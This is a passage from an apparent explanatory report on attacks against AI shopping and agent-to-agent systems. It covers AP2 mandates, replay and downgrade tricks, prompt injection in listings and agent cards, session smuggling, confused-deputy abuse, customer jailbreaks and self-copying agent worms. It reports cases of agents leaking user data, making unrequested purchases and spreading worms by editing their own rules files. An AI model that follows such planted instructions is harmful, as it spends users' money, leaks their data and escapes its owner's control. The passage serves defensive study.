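Suppose the user is at the screen and wants running shoes for at most $120. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent searches, picks a pair at $110 and fills a basket.
2. The shop signs the basket.
3. The agent asks the wallet which cards are available and selects one.
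4. The agent drafts both mandates, each containing the basket's hash, and passes them to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user approves them with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a token.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks the mandate against the basket and starts the payment.
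8. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to the basket, then charges the card. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

If the agent or the shop raises the price to $150 after step 5, the hash changes and the payment fails. The bank can also require an extra check from the cardholder, as with any online purchase. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the user sees and approves the final basket there. The mandates and receipts still provide evidence if the payment is later disputed.

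The "user's signature" can come from the user's key or the agent builder's. In one version, the user signs with a digital credential from a bank or another outside issuer. In the other, the agent builder signs with its own key after its software has obtained the user's consent. The shop then has to decide whether to trust the builder's assurance that the user agreed. AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the five roles. If the builder supplies the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, a flaw at that company could affect three roles.

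### The same purchase while the user is away

Version 0.2 also covers purchases that an agent completes alone, such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The final basket doesn't exist when the user gives approval, so the user approves "open" mandates, which set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular basket.

The documentation works through such a purchase. The open mandates allow one pair of a certain limited-edition sneaker, from one named shop, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key. After the user has approved them on the trusted surface and left, the agent finds the sneakers at $199 and signs the closed mandates with its own private key. The shop and the wallet check three things:

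- The open mandate carries a valid signature from the user or a trusted builder.
- The agent that signed the closed mandate holds the key named in the open one.
- The basket or payment meets every limit.

If they don't recognise a limit's type, they must treat the limit as failed. The shop can then ask for the user to return and approve the basket directly.

AP2 lets a mandate limit the shop, products, amount, card, date and repeat purchases, but does not require it to include all of these limits. The sneaker example is easy to limit because the user has already chosen the product and the shop, while someone who wants "running shoes for at most $120" has chosen neither. The agent could list suitable shoes and shops for the user to approve before the user leaves, but a planted review could influence that list. If the mandate omits the product and shop limits, the agent can buy from any shop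 that accepts the mandate.

The limit on a single payment also doesn't cap the total. Suppose a deceived agent uses the same $120 mandate to sign for two baskets of $110 each. AP2 prohibits the second signature until a receipt shows that the first attempt has failed, but an agent under an attacker's influence may not comply. Because AP2 treats the model as a potential attacker, its designers suggest that ordinary code should guard the agent's signing key, so that developers don't have to rely on the model to follow the rule. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

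The documentation defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If a shop and a wallet read that value in different units, they would enforce different limits.

### Replaying an old mandate

A signature remains mathematically valid after the purchase is over, so an attacker who keeps a copy of a signed approval may try to use it again (a replay attack). For example, a dishonest shop could present Monday's approval for a pair of shoes again on Tuesday.

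AP2 began with card payments, and its first version, 0.1, mainly covered purchases made with the user present. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers could reuse a version 0.1 mandate, or attach it to another transaction, without being detected.

Version 0.2, released in April 2026, made this harder. Each closed mandate now contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so an attacker can't pair it with an open mandate that has looser limits. An open mandate identifies the agent's key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. The shop must compare the basket's hash with its latest version of the basket, and the wallet releases a token only for a particular purchase. Mandates can also carry an expiry time, which AP2 recommends keeping as short as the task allows.

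An attacker may be able to avoid these protections by getting the agent to use the old version. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the agent's search for a shop and advertises a false address for the AP2 software, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that compares addresses loosely accepts it and connects to a server that supports only version 0.1. Every later signature check passes, but the purchase lacks the newer protections. The agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match and abandoning the purchase if it doesn't find one.

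### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

A fake shop that has a signing key and a payment processor can complete every step of an AP2 purchase. It signs a basket containing shoes it doesn't own, the user approves that basket, and the payment processor confirms that the token matches. The page that sold a false software licence accepted cards through Stripe, so a fake shop may have little trouble getting a processor.

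AP2 lists manipulation of an agent's product search among its threats. Its remedy is to cap the loss with the mandate's limits, not to prevent a bad choice. This helps when the limits are tight, but someone who allows $120 for shoes can still lose $120.

In *TessPay*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) object that AP2 assumes honest merchants and has no way to verify delivery before payment. They propose holding the money in escrow until the seller's side provides evidence that it has completed the task, such as an order receipt for a retail purchase. A fake shop can also issue a receipt, so escrow would need better proof, such as a courier's record that the parcel arrived.

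Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether planted text could change an agent's choice before anyone signed. They built a shopping system that followed AP2's earlier procedure for a user who is present. Its four agents handled shopping, selling, processing payments and supplying credentials, and all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

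With ordinary product descriptions, the system ranked suitable shoes first. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank it first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. In six trials, the product clearly conflicted with a user preference, such as brand. The other four are weaker evidence because the product partly fitted the request. The attacker needed only to control a product description, as any seller does, and had no access to signing keys or payment systems.

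In a second attack, a malicious user tried to talk the system into revealing other customers' data. The system exposed another user's data in 2 of 10 trials and made partial attempts to retrieve such data in 3 more. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking it again. Code that took the customer's identity only from the sign-in would have prevented that failure.

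Both results come from small samples of a single model, which is now well behind the newest ones. The 95% confidence interval for the data exposure rate, for example, runs from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues also counted a ranking attack as successful when the product came first, whether or not anyone bought it. A user who is present can reject the top-ranked product, but when the user is away, the agent can sign for it without anyone seeing the ranking, as long as the mandate allows the purchase.

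Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two hypothetical retail frauds devised with the help of language models. In one, an agent visits a coupon site while buying something for its user. Text planted on the site makes the agent add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the basket and hide the card from view. If the approval screen shows only the total, and the agent explains the extra $100 as taxes and fees, the user may approve the payment.

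AP2 could stop this version of the fraud. A trusted surface that displays the full basket would reveal the gift card. If the user is away and the mandate limits the basket to one pair of shoes, the shop must reject a basket containing anything else. The total would also exceed $120. None of this would help if the mandate allowed any product and set a high spending limit.

In the other scenario, a criminal hides instructions on the page of a cheap product. An agent that reads the page while arranging a return skips the shop's verification step, gives a fake tracking number and requests an instant refund. Unit 42 imagines criminals using bots to make 10,000 such returns in an hour. The shop loses the money, and a signed purchase mandate wouldn't prevent it because the purchase was genuine. The attack works only if the shop lets an agent skip verification, so the shop can protect itself by having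 its own software confirm each return before refunding it.

### Forty-eight threats in five designs

AP2 leaves many choices to developers, such as how many agents to use and which tools they share. In their August 2026 analysis, Aviv and colleagues examined five designs:

- One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent.
- Each of those agents also has its own tool server, which it reaches through MCP.
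- Several specialised agents work on each side, for example one that checks consent.
- A marketplace represents many sellers, so the mandate may name the marketplace and not the company that supplies the goods.
- The shopping agent and merchant agent share a tool server, so whoever controls it can influence both sides.

The researchers identified 48 threats and scored each in every design where it applied. Eight scored "High" (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one design.

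One of the eight is poisoned context, in which a product page or a tool's answer changes what the agent puts in a mandate before anyone signs it. To score a threat, the researchers average two ratings out of 10. A standard rating for software flaws reflects how easy the attack is and how much harm it does, and here it is 8.3. The other rating covers features of agents that could make the attack worse. It adds up ten factors, including autonomy, tool use and memory, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and here it is 6.5. The researchers multiply the average by 0.97 because they had demonstrated the attacks but had not seen criminals use them:

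(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Such scores help in deciding which problems to fix first, but 7.2 is not a probability or an estimate of losses. It is also close to the boundary, since lowering one of the ten factors by half a point would give 6.9, which is "Medium". Eight outside raters each scored some of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings agreed with the original band. This is good evidence that people can apply the method consistently, but not that it predicts real attacks.

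One demonstration uses poisoned context to enlarge a mandate. A user wants a camera for at most $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. One of the user's agents is supposed to raise an alarm if a draft mandate exceeds the request, but an update to its instructions now lets it accept differences that seem justified. A dishonest seller exploits this:

1. The seller's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
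2. The seller's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no shop.
3. The agent drafts a mandate for up to $80 that any shop can use. The checking agent accepts the seller's explanation.
4. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, and the user approves.
5. The seller charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

Every signature in this purchase is valid, though the attack requires an agent with weakened instructions and a user who accepts the explanation. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state when the mandate doesn't restrict the shop, and reject an amount above the user's limit. The trusted surface would need to get that limit directly from the user, since a deceived agent could pass on a different number.

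Other demonstrations exploit data that the signatures don't cover. In the AP2 reference software, the agent can attach risk information to a payment, and nobody checks where it came from. A thief who runs a shopping agent with a stolen card could falsely report that the cardholder had passed an extra security check. In another case, a payment platform serving many shops doesn't record which shop each token belongs to, so one shop can obtain a token issued for a rival's customer.

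The researchers ran these attacks on a system they had built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available at the time and Google's public software covered only part of the protocol. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not that any company's product is vulnerable. The researchers also built a scanner to find such flaws in other systems. In every run on their own test system, it missed poisoned context in the design with several agents per side, so a clean scan would be weak evidence of safety.

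### What other payment schemes prove

Several other schemes exist, and some can work with AP2. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's wider standard for shopping by agents, offers AP2 mandates as an extension to its checkout.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, handles card checkout. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists the protocol's specification for delegated payments as a draft. The agent's platform obtains a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant can rely on those limits, but the user doesn't sign the basket, so the merchant depends on the platform for assurance that the user agreed to it.

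Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly concerns the agent's identity. The agent signs its requests to the shop so that the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. This could help where merchants' fraud filters reject automated buyers. But the signature would still be valid if the agent had been misled by a planted review.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it also produces a signed record of what the user authorised. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Mastercard developed it with Google, and that the FIDO Alliance has received it along with AP2.

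x402 is a scheme for paying with cryptocurrency over the web. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price, a currency and an address to pay. The agent returns a signed payment, and a company called a facilitator checks it and completes the transfer. The signature proves that someone with the wallet's key authorised the payment. It doesn't identify the user or the agent, and it gives no assurance that the seller will deliver, because the agent pays first.

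The facilitator also checks the payment against the seller's payment requirements, with no access to what the user approved. If a dishonest seller asks for ten times the agreed price and the agent signs, the payment will still pass the facilitator's amount check.

### Why a signed payment must limit recipient, total and time

A card network can refuse a payment that exceeds a token's limits. With cryptocurrency, a program on the blockchain usually enforces the terms, and those terms may be broader than they appear in the wallet.

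In an example from You et al., a user wants a coffee subscription for at most 25 USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, paid by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a common type of authorisation called a permit. The wallet displays the coffee shop's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date, all of which match what the user wants.

The permit lets the shop's address spend 25 USDC from the user's account and send it to anyone. Friday is only the deadline for registering the permit on the blockchain. Once someone has registered it, the right to spend doesn't expire. A thief who steals the shop's key a month later can take the 25 USDC.

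The November 2026 paper therefore judges a signed object by everything its holder could do with it. The object is safe only if every possible series of payments stays within what the user approved. That requires three limits:

- **Recipient.** The signed terms must fix who receives the money. Otherwise, the holder can send it elsewhere.
- **Total.** If the holder can make payments v₁, v₂ and so on, their sum must not exceed the user's maximum. A limit of 25 USDC per payment is not enough if the holder can collect twice.
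- **Time.** The payment itself must happen within the approved period. A deadline for registering the authorisation doesn't guarantee this.

An honest agent can break the limit on the total by accident. Suppose it signs a payment of 25 USDC, gets no reply and signs a second one as a retry. Each payment on its own is within the limit, but the shop can collect both.

You et al. proved that these limits are necessary for the 13 types of signed object they studied, apart from objects that can't move money by themselves. They also built Closure, a program that checks an object before the wallet signs it. To test it, they generated 2,130 objects and ran nearly 63,000 simulated attacks on them. In 1,680 cases, an attack moved money in a way the user had not approved.

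Common checks missed many of the unsafe objects. A check that simulates the intended payment, as some wallets do, accepted 840 of the 1,680. Two other checks, one comparing the displayed details, including the expiry date, and one confirming that every address was on an approved list, both accepted 265. One of these was a permit for 285.09 USDC that also passed the simulation. The simulated attacker spent the money 30 days after the user's approval had expired. Closure rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted the other 450.

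The researchers chose which mistakes to include, so the numbers don't measure how often real agents request unsafe signatures. They also wrote both Closure and most of the attacks, so the same error in both could have gone unnoticed. To check for one, they ran a separate program that composed its own attacks on a sample of 71 objects. It found no unapproved payment from any object that Closure had accepted.

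In two test shops using x402 software, Closure allowed a 25 USDC payment to the approved address and refused one to a different address. In one of the shops, it also refused a 26 USDC payment to the approved address. Google's AP2 sample for x402 uses a type of authorisation that can satisfy all three limits, but the sample copies the recipient and amount from the payment request, so a wallet still has to compare them with the user's mandate.

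Closure takes that mandate as given. If a planted review has already led the user to approve the attacker's shoe shop, the checker allows a $110 payment to it because the address is approved, the amount is within the maximum, and the payment is on time.

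## How one agent attacks another through their messages

A seller's agent can hold a conversation with a shopping agent and adapt each message to the last answer. This gives a malicious seller several chances to mislead the shopping agent before the user approves a purchase, whereas a planted review gives an attacker only one.

### How agents find and address one another

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for conversations between agents, in April 2025. Its first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many shops run a sales agent.

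Suppose the shoe shop runs one. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes four kinds of object that the two agents use:

1. The shop publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card contains the agent's name, its skills, the web addresses that accept messages and the way callers must identify themselves. The shopping agent reads it to decide whether this seller can help.
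2. The shopping agent sends a message asking for running shoes in size 9 for at most $120. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.
3. The sales agent opens a task, which has its own number and a status such as "working" or "completed". It can pause the task to ask for more information or for an authorisation.
4. When the task is complete, the sales agent returns an artifact, such as a quote for a pair at $110.

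The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the sales agent answer a simple question with a single message, without creating a task. Neither agent can see the other's model, tools or memory, so the shopping agent has to judge the sales agent by its Agent Card and its answers. Payment takes place outside A2A, for example through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

### What authentication establishes

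An agent identifies itself in the header of each web request, separately from the message text (Red Hat, 2025). Ordinary software can check this identification, so persuasive wording in the message cannot make it accept a false one. The shopping agent can in turn use an encrypted connection to confirm that it has reached the server at a particular web address.

A shop can also sign its card. The signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AG2's *Card signing* adds that the signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it through a directory, while encryption protects only the connection.

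None of these checks shows whether a message is safe to act on. A dishonest shop can sign its card and identify itself correctly, and an attacker who controls an honest shop's agent can send harmful messages with the shop's valid identification. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind it. The A2A project's *A2A samples* tell developers to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted input, including its card, messages and artifacts.

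### Impersonating a shop in a directory

A shopping agent that knows the shop's web address can fetch the shop's Agent Card from there. Otherwise it may search a directory. A2A has no standard directory, so protection against impostors depends on whoever runs the one the agent uses.

An impostor could copy the card of a well-known shoe retailer, change only the address that receives messages, and list the copy in a directory. The shopping agent would then send its user's order and home address to the impostor. If the retailer signed its card and the shopping agent checks signatures, the check will fail because the address was changed. But the impostor could instead register a similar domain and create a new card for it with a valid signature. To detect this, the shopping agent has to learn the retailer's real domain from somewhere other than the directory. It can do that for a famous brand,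 but there may be no independent record of a small shop that the user has never heard of.

An attacker may be able to divert tasks to a rogue agent without imitating anyone. *Agent in the Middle*, by the security company LevelBlue, describes a proof of concept in which a rogue agent's card greatly exaggerates its abilities so that the agent assigning work will choose it for every task. The rogue agent then receives the user's data and can return false results.

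There seem to be no public cases of anyone impersonating a shop's A2A agent. Criminals already clone shops to deceive human customers, as they did with Russell & Bromley, so they would have a clear motive to impersonate agents too if shopping through A2A became common.

### False claims and fast offers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well shopping agents choose among competing sellers' agents. They built a simulated market in which customers' agents could search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant or particular services from a building contractor, along with features such as parking.

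In one experiment, a business could put one of five kinds of manipulation in its description: fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, a simple planted instruction, or a more forceful instruction disguised as an emergency alert. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to that business.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically paid the manipulative business less than once on average, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five manipulation tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

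A seller could gain an even bigger advantage by answering quickly. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. That range doesn't fit their result with the lowest first-offer rate, in which GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

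More choice also made the agents' purchases worse. When the researchers gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, the value of what customers received, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and accepted poor early offers. If so, a dishonest shoe seller could list dozens of agents in a directory and have each answer at once, though the researchers didn't test this.

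GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025. Newer models are probably better at resisting crude planted instructions, but they may still not wait for a second offer. A builder could require the agent to collect several offers before it pays, which should reduce the advantage of a fast offer with any model.

### Instructions hidden in a card or a reply

Suppose the shopping agent asks the sales agent whether the shoes come in a wide fitting. The sales agent answers the question and adds that the shopping agent should forward the user's last five order confirmations to get a loyalty discount. If the shopping agent complies, the seller receives mail it didn't need.

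A sales agent's request for private data can be harder to recognise as an attack than instructions planted in a product review. There is rarely a good reason for a product page to include text addressed to an AI agent, but a sales agent is supposed to send messages to the buyer's agent, and many of its requests are legitimate, such as those for a shoe size or a delivery address. The A2A protocol has a task status for requesting more information, so a seller trying to extract private data uses the same procedure as an honest one.

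The status for requesting authorisation is riskier, because the sales agent could use it to ask for a password or token. The A2A specification recommends sending credentials through a separate channel, since every agent that relays a message can read it. It also specifies that the status alone doesn't authorise anything. A shopping agent with a token in its context could still include it in an ordinary reply.

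An attack can start before the agents exchange any messages. *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), by the test-equipment company Keysight, describes a simulation in which an agent read other agents' cards to decide which should get a task. Instructions planted in one card could make the agent send its user's personal data to an attacker while it appeared to be delegating the task normally. A signature would not prevent this, because the card's real owner can sign a card that contains planted instructions.

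### Gradual manipulation over a long exchange

An attacker who can send many messages can spread an attack across them. Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent slips extra exchanges between a request and its answer. Underhill (2025) covered the research in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* for the news site eSecurity Planet.

In one test, the target was a financial assistant that could look up its user's investments and buy shares. The user asked for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that the testers controlled. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The assistant's answers gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation, including details of the portfolio. The testers could see 17 log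 entries between the request and the final answer in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary.

In a second demonstration, the research agent persuaded the assistant to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. This version assumed that the attacker already knew about the assistant's share-buying tool, which the first attack could have revealed.

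A dishonest shoe seller could use the same method. Its agent might ask for the user's size, then which shoes they have returned, then when someone will be home to sign for a parcel. It might also ask for the most the user would pay, and then quote $119 for shoes it sells to others for $90. Unit 42 suggests using software that compares each message with the original request and ends the conversation if it drifts off topic. Such software might have caught the share purchase, but it would probably miss questions like these, because each is plausible in a conversation about shoes.

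Unit 42 reports two demonstrations but no success rates, so they show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real attacks when it published the research. It also says the weakness is not a flaw in A2A, because the weakness could affect any system whose agents remember a conversation and trust each other.

### Persuading a more privileged agent to act

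Some builders divide work among agents and give only one of them dangerous permissions. For example, the shopping agent might have no way to pay, while a separate wallet agent accepts payment requests only from the shopping agent. The shoe seller can't contact the wallet agent directly, but its sales agent can falsely tell the shopping agent that the user has already agreed to a $115 deposit. If the shopping agent passes this on, the wallet agent becomes a confused deputy. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the request does come from the agent it trusts.

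Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, found this weakness in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. The repository used two kinds of agent. One sorted proposed code changes, which anyone could submit, but could only read and label them and post comments. The other could do more, including review changes, but was supposed to start only when a trusted contributor called it in a comment.

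The sorting agent posted comments from a trusted contributor's account, so an outsider could submit a code change whose description prompted the sorting agent to post a comment calling the second agent. The security check correctly confirmed that the comment came from a trusted account, and the second agent started following the outsider's instructions.

The sorting agent ignored Lisichkin's first attempts but complied once the request looked like a normal step in the project's rules for contributors. An attacker could use the second agent to edit other people's comments and make a proposed change appear to have passed review.

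Google then added another pair of agents with a similar weakness. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote code to fix the problems when a trusted contributor asked. The fixing agent ran on a machine that held a long-lived access token and a key to Google's cloud services. Lisichkin demonstrated an attack in which an instruction planted in a problem report led to the theft of the token. Outsiders couldn't tell how much access the token or the key would have given a thief.

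Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The company calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. The weakness was in a live system, and another researcher had already made the live sorting agent post a marker text. But Lisichkin ran the attack on a replica, and there is no sign that a criminal used it. Google accepted the first report in June 2026 and has since fixed the problem. It paid no reward for that report because a person would still have had to approve the malicious code.

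### Customers who manipulate a company's service agent

The shop can also be the victim. Customers or their agents can use direct prompt injection to try to talk a company's service agent into a refund or discount they aren't entitled to.

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models with 100 attack messages across 10 customer service settings, such as airlines, banks and shops. Each model received the company's instructions and one attack message, and wrote one reply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in to the customer, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker. The rates below are adjusted for differences between the settings and between the two judges.

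| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 was less safe than the older GPT-4o, but the type of company mattered more than the model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against airline agents, 28% against hotel agents, and 2% to 6% against agents for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. The test used an average of ten messages per kind of service, so the high airline rate may partly reflect how well those particular messages suited airlines.

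Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts and having the model combine them was the most effective technique, with a success rate of 26.2%. For example, a customer might first get the shop's agent to agree on what a "standard resolution" is, and then ask for one. Openly telling the model to ignore its instructions was the least effective, at 10.2%. Both judges ranked the techniques in the same order, which makes the scoring somewhat more credible, although each judge also scored its own model's replies.

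Zhang gave the models no tools, so a success means that the model agreed to a concession in writing. No refund took place, and a real shop's software might have refused one. But a real customer can keep trying, and an agent can do so at almost no cost. Attacks on the shopping service succeeded at least 13% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. Attempts on the same model are probably not fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, unless the customer's agent learns from each refusal.

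People have manipulated service agents outside laboratories. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The chatbot had no power to sell cars, and the dealer did not honour the offer. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office and set the prices. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and some free items, and the shop lost money.

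## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Lisichkin's attack on Google's code repository passed through two agents and ended there. If the planted text had also made the second agent post it where a third would read it, the attack could have continued without further work by the attacker. An agent worm is an instruction that makes each agent it takes over pass it on to further agents. It works in three steps:

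1. It takes hold when an agent reads it in a message, web page or skill and follows it.
2. It persists because the agent saves it somewhere it will read again, such as its memory or settings.
3. It moves on when the agent puts it, or a link to it, into something other agents will read.

Suppose the person who ordered running shoes receives an email that contains such an instruction. Their agent reads the email while looking for a delivery notice, saves the instruction in its notes, and adds it to every email it sends from then on. If the person's friends also have agents that read their mail, those agents may do the same.

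Journalists also use the term "AI worm" for malicious software that uses AI to break into computers. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports on a prototype that learns as it spreads, and *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) describes malware that makes decisions human hackers usually make. Anthropic has warned of small AI models that could clone themselves onto smart televisions and appliances, according to CBS News' *“AI worms” may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Such programs have to get onto a machine and run there, whereas an agent worm is only text, which the victim's own agent follows using permissions the user has already granted.

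Researchers built the first agent worms in 2024, as laboratory demonstrations. In March, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. It spread between simple email assistants that saved incoming mail and looked it up when drafting replies, so an assistant could copy planted text from a saved email into a reply. In October, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari described Prompt Infection, in which an instruction copies itself through a group of cooperating agents.

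### AgentWorm on unmodified OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Cass ran on. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it loads a file of operating rules into its context and treats them as instructions from its owner. The agent can edit this file, and by default nobody has to approve the change.

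The worm gets an agent to add two things to the file: a task to carry out every time the agent starts, and a rule to pass the worm on whenever the agent is active in a shared chat. The researchers spread the worm in three ways. An infected agent could share a link to a web page containing the instructions, recommend a malicious skill, or paste the instructions directly into the chat.

The researchers ran several copies of unmodified OpenClaw on one machine in an isolated network and infected the first agent by hand. That agent then had up to three attempts at its target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm, carried out its task after a restart and included the worm in its answer to a routine message. They ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three routes and three tasks, and the worm succeeded in 63% of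 the 2,250 trials.

| Model | Link to a web page | Skill | Pasted text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route overall, probably because an agent would normally find setup instructions in a skill. GLM-5 resisted most links and pasted texts but accepted nine in ten skills. However, Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of their test, so the 82% rate may leave out cases in which an agent would have declined to install the skill or a marketplace would have removed it first.

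Repeated attempts made the attack more likely to succeed. Kimi-K2.5 complied on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%. A model's refusal rate for a single message can therefore make it look safer than it is in a chat where an infected agent keeps sending messages.

The 63% figure may be too low for predicting spread, because it counts only trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. Averaged over the five models, agents passed the worm on in about 73% of trials. An agent that refuses the task can still pass the worm on, and Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Kimi-K2.5, for example, often blocked the task when it restarted, but still sent the worm out in 55% of trials.

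Other features of the test made it easier for the worm to spread. The simulated chat had no human members who might have noticed an odd request, and little else to distract the agent. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are poor evidence about Dots or Muse.

In a further 90 trials, the worm's saved instructions were still in the file after five restarts every time. The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design, and infected it in 57% of 60 trials. All 60 used MiniMax-M2.5, the model that complied most often on OpenClaw. Hermes has a scanner that checks new skills against more than 65 rules, which blocked the original versions every time but passed reworded ones that did the same things.

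### Why pasted text decays and a link does not

Zhang and colleagues also let the worm spread along chains of agents for up to five hops, where a hop is one transfer from an infected agent to a new one. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, those that used links averaged 4.1, and those that used pasted text averaged 3.0.

A language model that passes on a long text usually has to write it out again, and may shorten or rephrase it. The next model works from that version and changes it further. In the AgentWorm chains, senders at first claimed the authority of a coordinator and later only that of a fellow agent, and the directions for editing the rules file became vaguer. Eventually the message sounded like a suggestion, and the agent that received it didn't act on it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having the infected agent ask its victim to paste back the saved text, then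 check it word for word.

A link is short enough for a model to copy exactly, and it leads every agent to the same page. A skill's name works the same way, because each agent gets the package from the marketplace. Later victims therefore receive the same instructions as the first. If the web host takes down the page or the marketplace deletes the skill, all infected agents lose that way of spreading the instructions at once, whereas pasted text has no central copy to remove.

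The decay may not protect agents for long. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) used models to produce texts that survive being summarised. One model proposed a text, a second summarised or paraphrased it as a busy agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still persist, spread and have its intended effect. Repeating this process selected texts that kept their meaning when reworded.

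### A worm that crosses between agent programs

AgentWorm needed changes before it worked on Hermes. Zha and Wang wanted a worm that could spread between different agent programs without such changes, and tested three open-source programs. They did not name them because the developers were still working on fixes.

Zha and Wang first built a tool that reads a program's source code and traces which saved files end up in the model's context. It found 31 places where planted text could persist. In 26 of them, the program loads the file as if it were part of the user's message, and models obeyed planted text there more often than in files loaded as background instructions. They report the compliance rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

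The files most useful to an attacker were those that an agent checks on a schedule for work to do, because text planted there returns to the agent's context without anyone sending another message. In the tests, the worm made three hops between different programs with no human action after the first injection. It also caused agents with few permissions to hand work to agents with more permissions, and sent data out of agents' workspaces.

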